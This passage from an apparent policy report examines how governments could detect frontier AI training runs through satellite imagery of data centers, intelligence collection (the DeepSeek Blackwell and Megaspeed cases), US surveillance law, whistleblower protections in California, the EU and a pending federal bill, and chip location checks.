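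| 3 and 4 | May 23, 2026 | Finished exterior in March, plus a month's allowance after a statement by Oracle |
| 5 and 6 | September 10, 2026 | Oracle's statement to investors |
| 7 and 8 | November 1, 2026 | Extrapolation from the earlier buildings |

Land clearing began on May 31, 2024, 483 days before the first building was fully operational. A government watching the site would have had nearly 16 months to ask who was building it and why. The images were much less useful near the end of construction, because a building can look finished for months while technicians are still installing and testing the servers.

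The operational date for the last two buildings, which hold a quarter of the site's estimated capacity, is especially uncertain. Epoch AI assumed they would take as long as Building 3 to go from a similar stage of construction to operation. It used April as Building 3's operational date, although the same page gives May 23. Using the later date would give an estimate of mid-November. The latest high-resolution image on the page is from July 27.

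SynMax, which sells satellite monitoring, gives a date for Building 2 almost five months earlier than Epoch AI's. It reported that thermal images from a drone confirmed that the first two units were operational, and cited an industry database that put both online on July 31, 2025. Epoch AI saw trucks and construction equipment around Building 2 in late September and dates its full operation to December 24. They could both be right if the first servers started in July and the rest arrived over the following months. The gap matters to a government trying to work out the earliest possible date of a training run, because many runs take less time than that.

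The catalogue also takes time to update. Oracle told investors on September 10 that six buildings were ready, but Epoch AI did not add the fifth and sixth to the site's capacity until October 28, 48 days later. An official who also followed Oracle's statements would have known sooner.

### Coverage of chips and coverage of sites

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that Epoch AI had identified the facilities housing only 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. The 20.2 million are probably H100-equivalents rather than physical chips, since in May 2026 Epoch AI gave a world total of around 20 million H100-equivalents. The 15% was probably out of date when the paper was published in July, because the paper cites the 2025 edition of Epoch AI's catalogue. On November 6, 2026, Epoch AI estimated that its catalogue covered 45% of the world's AI computing capacity,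 with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 78%.

It is easier to trace chips to an owner than to a building. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI had linked 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips, or 78%, to the company that owned them. It had attributed another 1.12 million to China as a whole, and 3.36 million to a mix of smaller and unknown owners. But Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* lists rented chips under the cloud company, not the developer using them, and its figures for China leave out smuggled chips. The five largest cloud and internet companies owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. A chip known to belong to one of them could still be in any of many buildings.

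A catalogue can omit most of the world's chips and still include most of the sites that could host a frontier run. Suppose the world had 20 million H100s, split between ten large sites with 500,000 each and 1,500 small sites with 10,000 each. A large site could complete a run the size of Grok 4's in 29 days, while a small site would need about four years. A catalogue of the ten large sites would cover only 25% of the chips but would include every site that could complete such a run alone in a reasonable time.

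The real distribution is less tidy but also concentrated. The five largest sites that Epoch AI lists hold about 4.9 million H100-equivalents, equal to about a quarter of world supply in May. Epoch AI prioritizes large sites, which are also more likely to attract press coverage. Its coverage of American sites that could host a frontier run is therefore probably well above 45%, though nobody can calculate the exact share without a complete list of sites.

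The catalogue probably covers a smaller share of data centers outside the United States. Most of the listed sites are in the United States, and many other countries publish fewer permits. Epoch AI partly compensates by including smaller sites in other countries than it would in the United States. A secret government site would be the hardest to add, because there might be no announcement or news report to prompt a search.

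The catalogue is also less complete on users than on buildings. When it had 96 sites, Epoch AI named the chips' owner for 86 of them and the users for 71, and labelled each identification confident, likely or speculative. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha*, for instance, names Google DeepMind as the site's user but marks this as speculative, even though Epoch AI has measured the building's cooling almost exactly.

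### How visibility falls with size

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can reliably detect data centers above about 10 megawatts, which they equate with roughly 10,000 H100s. At this report's earlier figure of 1.3 kilowatts per chip, 10 megawatts would power about 7,700 H100s.

The limit comes from a 2025 test by Joshua Clymer, who built a program to recognize data centers in satellite images. The program found every data center above 10 megawatts in the available sample and missed all four below that size. The largest of those four drew 3.2 megawatts, so the test cannot show where between 3.2 and 10 megawatts detection starts to fail. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the limit rests on this single analysis, and add that a greater effort might find smaller sites and that intelligence agencies may have better methods than the public research describes.

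Cooling equipment is another reason to expect a limit near 10 megawatts. A data center of that size usually needs cooling towers or large chillers, although its computing equipment can fit in a building of about 2,000 square metres. Only 3% of American commercial buildings up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones, so a small building with one stands out. A one-megawatt site can use the kind of chiller found on hospitals and hotels. A 0.1-megawatt facility fits in a 12-metre container with ordinary air-conditioning units.

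Searching for smaller data centers also means checking more buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers worldwide above 10 megawatts, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. Cryptocurrency mines can be mistaken for data centers because they are also buildings full of hot machines. The US Energy Information Administration has identified 137 of these mines in the United States, some as large as 500 megawatts.

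A cluster of 5,000 H100s would draw about 6.5 megawatts, below the proposed detection limit. On its own, it would need about 19 months to perform 10^26 operations and nearly eight years to match Grok 4, so missing it would matter little if frontier runs stayed on single sites. Small sites working together across a wide area would be harder to find than one large campus. Each generation of chips also does more computing per watt, so a site of a given size will become more capable without becoming easier to see.

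Koopmanschap and Barten also warn that nobody can rule out a deliberately hidden site with the equivalent of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, although hiding one at the upper end would be difficult. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, prefer to track chips from the factory onward because they expect this to be more reliable than counting on governments to discover secret data centers. They still want governments to monitor data centers.

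### Heat, cooling and the work inside

A satellite image can show that a building is in use. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* records that a June 2025 image of Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia showed coloured smears on some of the cooling fans at one building. Moving fan blades can leave such smears because a satellite camera can capture each colour at a slightly different moment. In March 2026, water vapour above the same building suggested that it was still operating. A neighbouring building, where a crane was still at work, had no vapour above it, but its fans were turning by May.

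Cooling activity could in principle indicate how much power the chips are using, since nearly all of that power becomes heat that the cooling equipment has to remove. But an air-cooled system works harder on a hot afternoon than on a cold night to remove the same amount of heat, and vapour is easier to see in cold, damp air. An analyst would have to correct for the weather and know how the operator shares the load between cooling units. A single image also shows cooling activity only at the moment it was taken.

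Thermal images can show which cooling units are warm, and therefore whether a building that looks finished has started to operate. Like the thermal images of the turbines at Colossus, they do not directly measure electricity use. Drones can take these images from close range, but Koopmanschap and Barten note that a state can refuse access to its airspace, while satellites need no permission. Classified satellites may produce better thermal images.

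Even a precise measurement of load would not show whether the chips were training a model or serving users. Epoch AI estimates that the sites in its catalogue use 60% to 80% of their power capacity on average, so high load is normal and does not indicate training. Power draw rises and falls rapidly during pre-training, but a thermal image would not show these swings because metal and cooling water change temperature much too slowly.

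Frequent images over several days might show whether the load followed users' waking hours, but a steady load would be as ambiguous in images as on a power meter. Low cooling activity is stronger evidence than high activity. If most of a site's cooling equipment stayed off during a hot week, officials could be fairly confident that its chips were not doing a frontier run.

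## Intelligence collection on foreign runs, from DeepSeek to Megaspeed

A government that cannot question a developer or inspect its site can still spy on it. For the United States, spying matters most in China, because no American reporting duty applies to a Chinese company that trains there on its own chips. Two intelligence cases became partly public in 2026. One concerned the chips the Chinese developer DeepSeek had used to train a model, and the other concerned Megaspeed, a Singapore data center company that American officials suspected of passing Nvidia chips to China.

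### Four kinds of collection

Signals intelligence is the method most likely to reveal a run in progress. It includes intercepted calls and messages, and data copied from hacked computers. Engineers write to each other when a job fails and restarts, and the software that assigns jobs to chips logs each job. An agency that could read those messages or logs might learn of a run within hours. But it has to know whose communications to look for, and encryption or an isolated internal network can keep it out.

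A human source inside the company could explain what the messages leave out, such as whether a job is the main run or an experiment. Such sources are hard to recruit in China. The Diplomat's *The CIA Is Making a New Push to Recruit Chinese Officials* reports that Chinese security services eliminated the CIA's sources there between 2010 and 2012, and that the United States has struggled to replace them. In May 2025 the CIA published two Mandarin videos inviting officials to cooperate. Weeks earlier, Chinese courts had sentenced one man to death and another to life in prison for similar offences. A source facing that risk may wait weeks for a safe moment to report.

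Procurement and financial records, such as customs declarations, invoices and loan documents, can reveal how many chips a company has bought, even before training starts, but not how it uses them. Classified satellites may take sharper or more frequent images than commercial ones, but they have the same basic limits. They are most useful when analysts already know where to look from an intercepted message or a shipping address.

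The table gives the most that each method could reasonably provide.

| Method | Does the site exist? | What chips does it hold? | Who is using them? | Are they training a frontier model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intercepted communications | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, possibly within hours |
| Human sources | Yes | Yes, with the right access | Yes | Yes, but perhaps weeks late |
| Procurement and financial records | Sometimes, from a delivery address | Type and number bought | The buyer, who may not be the user | No |
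| Classified imagery | Yes, if the site is large | A rough estimate | No | No |

### DeepSeek's Blackwell chips

On February 23, 2026, a senior Trump administration official told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained its latest model on Blackwell, Nvidia's most advanced chip, which US export controls bar from China. According to The Straits Times' *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban*, the official said the chips were probably in DeepSeek's data center in Inner Mongolia and that the US expected the company to remove technical signs of American hardware. The official would not say how the government knew this or how DeepSeek had obtained the chips.

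If the official was right, the government could at least partly answer all four questions. It knew of a site, a type of chip, a user and a completed training job. The public did not learn the number of chips or the dates of the run.

Nvidia declined to comment, and DeepSeek did not respond. Telegraph India's *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban* reports that a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson said she was not aware of the circumstances, and that the Chinese embassy in Washington accused the US of stretching the idea of national security too far. Neither statement addressed whether DeepSeek had the chips.

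Technical evidence came in November. A model's parameters start as computer-generated random numbers, and traces of those numbers remain after training. Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell* recovered such traces from published models and searched for the hardware and settings that would reproduce them. Both versions of DeepSeek's V4, probably the model the official meant, matched Blackwell chips. The method also gave the right answer for all 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware.

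That is good evidence that DeepSeek had access to Blackwells, and reasonable evidence that it trained V4 on them, although a developer could in principle create the starting values on one chip and train on another. The fingerprint does not show where the chips were, so the claim about Inner Mongolia still rests on one unnamed official. The test also works only after a developer publishes its model's parameters, so it cannot be used on models kept private. V4 came out in April, and the analysis appeared more than six months later.

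The official described the training as finished, so February 23 is too late to count as notice of a run in progress. Unemployment Labs estimates that the larger V4 model took two to three months to train, which would put the start in late December 2025 at the latest. Earlier reports may have overlapped with the run. The Insider's *Китайский стартап DeepSeek обучил новую ИИ-модель* mentions December press claims that DeepSeek was using Blackwells from servers that smugglers had taken apart for shipping. American agencies knew of the run by February 23 at the latest, but they could have known during training or even before it.

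The official also expected the model to appear as soon as the following week, but DeepSeek released V4 at least five weeks after the statement. The company may have changed its plans, or the government may have known more about the hardware than about the schedule.

V4 was a small training run by the standards of 2026. Unemployment Labs' best estimate is that the larger model was trained on 2,000 to 2,500 Blackwell chips. At about two kilowatts each, 2,500 chips would draw five megawatts, half the power at which satellites can reliably detect a data center. In three months, those chips would provide roughly 2×10^25 FLOP, or about twice that in an 8-bit format. Both figures are less than a tenth of the estimate for Grok 4. Intelligence agencies can therefore find training runs that are too small for a search of satellite images, if they are already watching the developer.

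### Megaspeed: what officials knew and what they did

Megaspeed buys Nvidia chips, installs them in Southeast Asia and rents them to Chinese companies, including Alibaba. The rentals were legal in themselves, but American investigators suspected that some of the chips were also going to China, which would have been illegal. Megaspeed denies this.

The dates below come mainly from two accounts. Legal 500's *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026) sets out a joint statement by the Commerce and Justice Departments. Swan, Haberman and colleagues' *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang reportedly targeted in Chinese spy plot* relies on people briefed on classified surveillance of Alice Huang, a Megaspeed executive. NDTV's *A Chinese Spy, Nvidia's CEO And A Secret Memo* describes a memo by Secretary of State Marco Rubio.

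| Date | What officials reportedly knew or suspected | What the government did |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Signs that chips might be going to China; in a late visit to a Malaysian site, Nvidia equipment still in boxes | Commerce opened an investigation |
| May–June 2025 | Nvidia's sales to Megaspeed were relevant to the case | Commerce requested the records, inspected Megaspeed and interviewed Alice Huang |
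| About October 2025 | Surveillance linked Alice Huang to Chinese intelligence | Officials briefed President Trump, who chose not to act |
| Late 2025 | Months of evidence from Commerce's investigators | Commerce paused, and Justice took over |
| By May 2026 | Rubio's classified memo warned of a possible Chinese operation | No public action against Megaspeed |
| November 23, 2026 | A "significant risk" of diversion | Commerce put Megaspeed on the Entity List |

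Companies on the Entity List cannot receive controlled American goods without a license, which the government usually refuses. The government added Megaspeed to the list 17 months after the inspection, but only 25 days after The New York Times published the story by Swan and colleagues.

### Disagreement over the same intercepts

Swan and colleagues reported on October 29 that American officials had concluded Alice Huang was a Chinese intelligence asset who passed information to Beijing. The surveillance also revealed her close relationship with Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who is not related to her. China called the accusation a groundless smear, and Alice Huang did not respond to requests for comment.

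Business Standard's *US officials divided over Chinese spying claims after Jensen Huang's return*, a Reuters report, says that officials agreed on the underlying facts but not on what they meant. Rubio's memo had indicated that China's Ministry of State Security had recruited her, but the FBI assessed that the intelligence did not show she was an officer or asset of Chinese intelligence. The CIA found no clear sign that she had passed on sensitive national security information, but acknowledged that new evidence might emerge. Attorney General Todd Blanche said that the Justice Department had reached no conclusion, according to NDTV Profit's *Is The Spy Narrative Falling Apart?*.

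Intercepts about a training run could be just as ambiguous. An engineer's message about "the big job" might refer to a frontier run, a large experiment or a batch of customer requests, and two agencies could interpret it differently.

### What the purchase records added

Nvidia told the US government that its inspectors had found Megaspeed's hardware where it should be. Bloomberg then compared that account with trade records and found that Nvidia had left out about 50,000 units sold through its hardware partners, according to Business Today's *Nvidia intervened in US’ probe of Megaspeed chip smuggling case*. An agency that relied only on Nvidia's count would have missed those units. Nvidia later said it had inspected more warehouses containing the omitted hardware, but would not say how many chips were there.

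Purchase records can also show what a buyer is capable of. According to Malaysian records cited by Business Today, Megaspeed imported at least 17,544 Nvidia GB300 processors, which have roughly the computing power of 44,000 H100s. One customer using all of them together could have performed 10^26 operations in about 66 days, though the records don't show that anyone did.

Documents from China's central bank show that companies close to Alice Huang financed AI data centers in China with equipment worth $301 million, much of it in Shanghai, according to ExtraDienst's *Nvidia-Skandal spaltet US-Geheimdienste*. At Unemployment Labs' figure of $70,000 per chip, that sum would buy about 4,300 Blackwells, which would need around nine months to reach 10^26 operations. The actual number of Blackwells could be much lower, since the equipment may have included older chips, networking and cooling.

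Two years of investigation produced public evidence about Megaspeed's sites, chips and customers, but none about the date or size of any training run. Senator Maria Cantwell cited reports that Alibaba and ByteDance had trained models on advanced Nvidia chips overseas, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten*. Those reports, if accurate, would answer the fourth question only in general terms and after the fact.

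### Why the government waited

Accounts of the delay differ. In August 2025, Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, asked Commerce investigators for a meeting and said that their superior, Jeffrey Kessler, had authorized the contact. The investigators refused. NDTV Profit's *US Commerce Probe Into Megaspeed Halted After Nvidia Intervened* reports that Kessler told them to follow standard procedure, and that there is no evidence he ordered them to share information or change their findings. Business Today's account, which is less favourable to Kessler, says that staff had to send requests involving Nvidia through him or get his approval first, and that the case made no further progress at Commerce after the pause despite sufficient evidence.

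In December, current and former officials told CBS News that dozens of investigations into Nvidia chips had stalled at Commerce and that frustrated investigators had begun taking cases to the FBI. In the CBS News article, *Lutnick, deputies impeded probes into Nvidia chip smuggling, insiders say*, a spokesman for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called the claims of interference "completely false." The joint statement credits Commerce with finding the suspicious activity and with the enforcement work that came before the criminal case.

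Officials also had legitimate reasons for caution. Prosecutors may not want another agency to alert a suspect, and public action can expose a source. Swan and colleagues say it is unclear whether protecting the surveillance influenced the decision not to warn Jensen Huang. But these reasons do not fully explain the delay in listing Megaspeed, which already knew it was under investigation after the June 2025 inspection. Commerce can list a company on reasonable suspicion of a risk, without proof of a crime. Other agencies had proposed a listing before the scandal broke, according to IBTimes UK's *US Suspended Chip-Smuggling Probe Into Firm*.

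Trade policy may have mattered more than the evidence. Swan and colleagues report that Trump was wary of disrupting Nvidia's sales and complicating relations with China. DeepSeek's treatment fits this explanation. The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026) notes that Washington has held off adding DeepSeek to the Entity List, even though an official had accused it of using banned chips nine months earlier. Better intelligence would not have removed these trade and diplomatic concerns. Measuring lag therefore requires separate dates for when an agency learns of a run and when the government acts, which were more than a year apart in the Megaspeed case.

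### Limits on collection against American companies

Most of the largest known data centers belong to American companies, and American intelligence agencies are not allowed to collect intelligence on them as they do on DeepSeek. Executive Order 12333, which President Reagan issued in 1981, sets the agencies' basic rules. It treats a company incorporated in the United States as a "United States person" unless a foreign government directs and controls it. OpenAI and Anthropic therefore have protections similar to those of an American citizen, including at sites they use abroad.

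Agencies may collect information about such companies only under procedures the attorney general has approved and for purposes the order lists, including foreign intelligence. The order defines foreign intelligence as information about foreign governments, organizations and people, or about international terrorists. An OpenAI training run in Texas does not qualify just because it is important. Agencies other than the FBI may not collect foreign intelligence inside the country to learn about Americans' domestic activities.

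To wiretap someone in the United States for intelligence purposes under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978, the government normally has to show a special court probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent. An ordinary American developer is neither. Section 702 of the act, which Congress added in 2008 and has to renew periodically, was designed for surveillance of foreigners abroad with the help of American communications companies. It prohibits targeting an American company, or targeting its foreign contacts as a pretext for reading the company's messages.

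The agencies' charters narrow the options further. Under the National Security Act of 1947, the CIA has no police or subpoena powers and no internal security role. The NSA's signals intelligence mission is to collect on foreign targets. It can test American models under the June 2026 order because developers volunteer them. Jay Clayton's second role as head of the Super Intelligence Force gives the director of national intelligence no new surveillance powers. A president acting alone could amend Executive Order 12333, but changing either statute would require an act of Congress.

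Surveillance of foreigners still picks up some Americans. Agencies normally hide an American's name in their reports, and officials who need it must ask for it, a process called unmasking. Officials identified Jensen Huang this way in the surveillance of Alice Huang, according to The Free Press Journal's *Alice Huang, Close Friend Of Nvidia’s Jensen Huang*. The same protection applies to American companies. If a Chinese engineer mentioned an American developer's new run in an intercepted call, the report would normally leave out the developer's name.

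Congress passed the 1978 act after a Senate committee found that intelligence agencies had spied on civil rights leaders, opponents of the Vietnam War and other Americans. Loosening these limits to find training runs would bring back the risk of such spying, and a reporting law could obtain the same information openly.

### Lawful ways to learn about domestic runs

The simplest lawful method is for an agency to ask a developer for its training schedule, since Executive Order 12333 permits collection with a company's consent.

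The government needs a legal purpose to compel disclosure. A grand jury can subpoena a developer's records in a criminal investigation, but training a large model is not a crime. The Commerce Department can demand records about exports, which would help with chips that leave the country but not with chips that stay in the United States. The Defense Production Act lets the government ask broader questions about industry, as the January 2024 survey showed.

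Counterintelligence is a less direct way to learn about training runs. If the FBI investigates an attempt to steal a model, it may have to learn where the developer keeps the parameters, which cluster is using them and who has access. It can also warn a company that spies are targeting it, and the company may reveal a run while asking for help. But what the FBI learns this way depends on where foreign spies are active, so it could miss an American run that attracted no suspicious attention.

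Foreign developers that train inside the United States are easier to collect intelligence on. If a Chinese company rented 100,000 chips in Texas, its staff in China would be lawful targets for foreign intelligence, even though the November rule on rented chips would not apply. An American subsidiary would complicate collection because it would count as a United States person unless the Chinese government directed and controlled it.

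### What remains classified

Nobody outside the government can calculate what share of foreign training runs intelligence agencies find, because the number found is secret. Even the agencies can only estimate how many they have missed. The public also cannot tell how often the agencies mistook an experiment for a frontier run, or whether they learned about DeepSeek's Blackwell chips from an intercept, an informant or a shipping record.

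Public cases are a poor sample of intelligence collection on foreign runs. Officials have reason to hide their failures and their best sources, and they may disclose a success to influence policy. The DeepSeek claim appeared while Washington was arguing over which chips to sell to China.

Secrecy can limit checking inside the government too. Reuters reported that the intelligence on Alice Huang was not shared with Congress, and that the National Security Council held no cabinet-level meetings about her and Nvidia.

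## Whistleblowers inside AI developers and data centers

American intelligence agencies are not allowed to spy on OpenAI or Anthropic to find their training runs, but people who work on those runs can volunteer what they know. Unlike an agency's informants, whistleblowers act on their own initiative, usually to expose wrongdoing rather than report training schedules. Whistleblower laws are also meant for exposing wrongdoing, so they are poorly suited to disclosures about a secret but lawful training run.

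### Who knows what

Researchers at an AI developer know which model the company is training, what stage the training has reached and roughly how much computation it will use. But they can work from San Francisco without learning which building the chips are in. Infrastructure engineers, who assign chips to jobs, know the cluster, the number of chips and the start time, though they may know the model only by a code name. Electricians, cooling technicians and guards know the building, and utility staff know how much power it draws, but none of these workers can easily tell whether the chips are training a model or serving customers.

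Renting chips divides this knowledge between companies. At Abilene, Oracle owns the chips and OpenAI uses them, so an OpenAI researcher and an Oracle technician might each know only part of what an official needs. Probably only a small group of senior managers and engineers know about the model, the cluster and the building. They also tend to hold the most equity, so they have the most to lose by reporting.

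### California's SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) gives its strongest protection to "covered employees", meaning those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report a violation of the act, or a lawful activity if they have reasonable cause to believe that it poses a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. Such a risk must threaten death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model that gives expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes control.

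A covered employee can report to California's attorney general, a federal authority, or a manager or colleague with the power to investigate. The list does not include journalists.

Other employees have a narrower right. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, a legal analysis, explains that California's general labor law protects any employee who reports a violation of law, including SB 53, but not one who reports a danger that breaks no law. It is also unclear who counts as a covered employee. A court could include everyone with some responsibility for information security, or only part of the safety team, so an engineer who assigns chips to jobs might or might not be covered.

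Contractors have neither protection. Early drafts covered them, according to San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, and a California Assembly analysis lists the removal of contractors among the amendments. The rules also apply only to employment under California law, so they would do little to protect an electrician in Abilene or a technician in Memphis.

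A secret but lawful run would not normally qualify. SB 53 does not require a developer to announce the start of training, and a large job is not in itself a specific danger to 50 people. An employee would need some further fact, such as that the company had announced a pause in training for safety reasons and then quietly carried on. The announcement could be a materially false statement about how the company manages catastrophic risk, which the act prohibits. An employee of a large developer could also report a run that broke the company's published safety framework. Either report would probably reveal the run.

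Government projects are harder to report because the act excludes lawful federal activity from its definition of catastrophic risk and does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's federal contract.

Large developers must also offer covered employees an anonymous internal reporting channel. They must send monthly updates to the person who reported and quarterly reports to directors and officers. An employee who tried this channel first and waited for one update would wait about a month, long enough for a 29-day training run to finish.

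### The EU AI Office's tool

The AI Office opened its reporting tool on November 24, 2025, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Office Launches Whistleblower Tool to Report AI Act Breaches*. The European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* page invites reports from people "professionally connected" to a provider of a general-purpose model. That wording seems to cover contractors, and perhaps staff of a cloud company that hosts the training. Whistleblowers can report harmful practices or violations of the AI Act and attach documents. Officials can ask follow-up questions through a secure inbox while the whistleblower stays anonymous.

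A utility worker with no such connection could try a separate complaint tool, which is open to any person or organization. But CADE's *European Commission introduces new channels for reporting AI Act violations* describes the tool as covering AI systems, so a complaint about a model still in training might fall outside its scope.

A hidden run is more likely to qualify in the EU than in California, because a provider that misses the two-week deadline for notifying the Commission breaks the law. Few engineers would know whether their company had sent the notification, but the AI Office could check a report against its own files the same day. A hidden run for a model that will never reach the EU market would generally be lawful, so a report about it would give the Office little to act on.

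eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* reported that the EU's Whistleblower Directive, which prohibits retaliation, would not automatically cover reports about the AI Act until August 2, 2026. Until then, the tool protected its users mainly through confidentiality. Even after that date, the directive would offer little protection to an engineer in California whose employer is subject mainly to American courts.

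The AI Office is supposed to tell whistleblowers what it has done about their report within three months, or within six in exceptional cases. If someone reported a one-month training run on its second day, the Office could reply two months after the run ended and still meet the three-month deadline.

### The federal bill

Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act on May 15, 2025. It was still pending on November 5, 2026, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). Grassley had tried in late September to pass it by unanimous consent, a procedure that a single senator can block. Like the data center bills, it will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first. A new version seems likely, because three of the six original sponsors are Democrats, whose party will then control both chambers.

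H.R. 8516, a package of more than 20 earlier AI proposals, also includes support for AI whistleblowers, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Anthropic's draft bill would protect them too, as Baker Botts notes.

The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, a U.S. Senate bill, would cover current and former employees and independent contractors of almost any employer, including a cloud company's technicians and a utility's engineers as well as a developer's researchers. They could report to a regulator, a law enforcement agency, the attorney general, any member of Congress, or a manager.

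Under the bill, a developer's secrecy about a lawful training run would not by itself be grounds for a protected report, since no federal law requires developers to announce runs. But the bill covers security lapses that could let someone steal state-of-the-art AI, which gives data center staff a way to report that SB 53 does not. A technician who found unlocked server rooms at a site training a frontier model could report the lapse, and would have to identify the site. Someone who learned that a company was training on illegally exported chips could report that as a violation of export law.

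| | California's SB 53 | EU tool | Federal bill (pending) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can report | Safety staff for dangers and violations; other employees for violations only | People professionally connected to a provider | Employees and contractors, current and former |
| What they can report | Catastrophic danger or a breach of the act | Harmful practices or a breach of the AI Act | Breach of federal law, unaddressed danger or security lapse |
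| Who receives it | State attorney general, federal authorities, managers | AI Office | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress, managers |
| Does a lawful, unreported run qualify? | No, without a specific danger | Generally no, but failing to notify may itself be unlawful | No, without a danger or security lapse |

LawAI describes SB 53's whistleblower provisions as a way to enforce the law's transparency rules. Whistleblower protections could likewise help enforce a duty to report training runs. Had the Commerce Department finished its 2024 reporting rule, a developer that hid a large run would have broken federal law, and anyone who knew could have reported it under Grassley's bill. Without a duty to report runs, these laws mostly protect people who mention a run while reporting something else.

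### What AI staff have disclosed

*Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that the OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in equity in 2024 by refusing to sign a lifelong agreement not to criticize the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. That June, he and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter saying that confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing concerns. Ordinary whistleblower laws did not help, they wrote, because the risks they feared were not yet illegal.

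Officials could read the letter the day it appeared, but Grassley didn't introduce his bill until about 11 months later. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* gives restrictive severance and nondisclosure agreements as a reason for the bill. More than 15 months after the letter, California's governor signed SB 53, which prohibits contracts that block protected reports. The bill and the California law might both have happened without the letter.

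In January 2026, OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising child-safety concerns. This case did not involve a training run either. The company said the dismissal was unrelated to the issues she had raised and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues argue that almost nobody can prove retaliation in such a case, and that coworkers draw their own conclusions about the reason for the dismissal.

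None of these disclosures concerned the existence or location of a run. An unnamed source came closer by telling the Daily Memphian about the Colossus schedule two to six weeks before the claimed start of training. But the source told a newspaper rather than an authority, and may not have worked for xAI.

### The chance that somebody reports

Suppose that *n* people know about a run and each independently has a chance *p* of reporting it in a given month. The chance of at least one report that month is

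P = 1 − (1 − p)^n.

With 200 people, P is about 87% if each has a 1% chance and about 18% if each has a 0.1% chance. P also depends on the length of the run, as the table shows for the same 200 people.

| Monthly chance per person | 6-day run | One-month run | Three-month run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 33% | 87% | 99.8% |
| 0.1% | 4% | 18% | 45% |

Far fewer than 200 people may know enough. If only 20 can name both the model and the building, the chance of a report that answers all four questions within a month is 18%, even at the higher rate.

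These figures are illustrative, and the assumption of independence is certainly wrong. People at one company work under the same managers, sign the same agreements and hear the same account of what the run is for. Suppose nobody at nine companies out of ten would ever report, while each person at the tenth has a 10% chance of reporting each month. The average is still 1% per person, but the chance of a report from a company picked at random falls from 87% to about 10%. Colleagues also wait for each other or act together. The 13 people who signed in 2024 all signed the same letter, and a government could receive several reports about one run and none about five others.

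Nobody knows the true reporting rate. To estimate it, a researcher would need to know how many people knew about each run and how many of them reported it. California keeps employees' reports confidential. Its attorney general must publish anonymized totals every year from 2027, but those won't include people who knew something and didn't report it. For an ordinary run, the rate could be far below 0.1%, because most staff would see nothing to report.

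### False reports, secrets and retaliation

An employee may mistake a large experiment for a frontier run, and someone with a grudge may invent one. SB 53 and the federal bill both protect a person who reasonably believes the report, which covers honest mistakes but not deliberate lies. Officials still have to check reports, and could do so by asking for the building, the number of chips and the start time, then seeing whether the site could support such a run. LawAI doubts that California's agencies have the expertise to assess AI risks, and says the attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene when nobody has broken a law. A correct report of a lawful run might therefore go no further than the attorney general's office.

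Developers worry that reports will expose trade secrets. SB 53 exempts employees' reports from public records requests and requires officials to consider trade secrets, cybersecurity and national security before passing the reports on. A report about a training run also needs to contain few secrets, because the developer's name, the site and the date would be enough to start an inquiry without any code or parameters.

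Retaliation is harder to prevent. Under SB 53, an employee has to show that a protected report probably contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have taken the same action without the report. A court can order the company to stop retaliating while the case continues. The federal bill would add reinstatement and double back pay, and no employment contract could waive those rights or force the dispute into arbitration first.

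California's labor commissioner can impose a fine of up to $10,000 for retaliation, which is small for a large frontier developer with annual revenue above $500 million. LawAI also points out that SB 53 lets employees use the internal channel if they act in good faith, but protects them from retaliation only if they have reasonable cause. An employee could follow the company's procedure correctly and still have no claim under that section if the company worked out who they were. Identifying them might not be difficult when only 20 people know the relevant facts. Ganz and Koch, in *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI*, think the state could make up for some of the law's weaknesses through how it interprets the text.

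The Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers who report securities fraud, but Grassley's bill would not pay those who report on AI. Payments could make up for lost equity, which was nearly $2 million in Kokotajlo's case, but they would also give people a reason to exaggerate. Payments for reporting a lawful training run would also be difficult to fund, because there would be no fine to draw on.

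## Location checks built into AI chips

An AI chip could report its location automatically whenever it is switched on and connected to a network. American lawmakers want such reports mainly to catch chip smuggling to China, but a government could also use the reports to learn where large numbers of chips are running.

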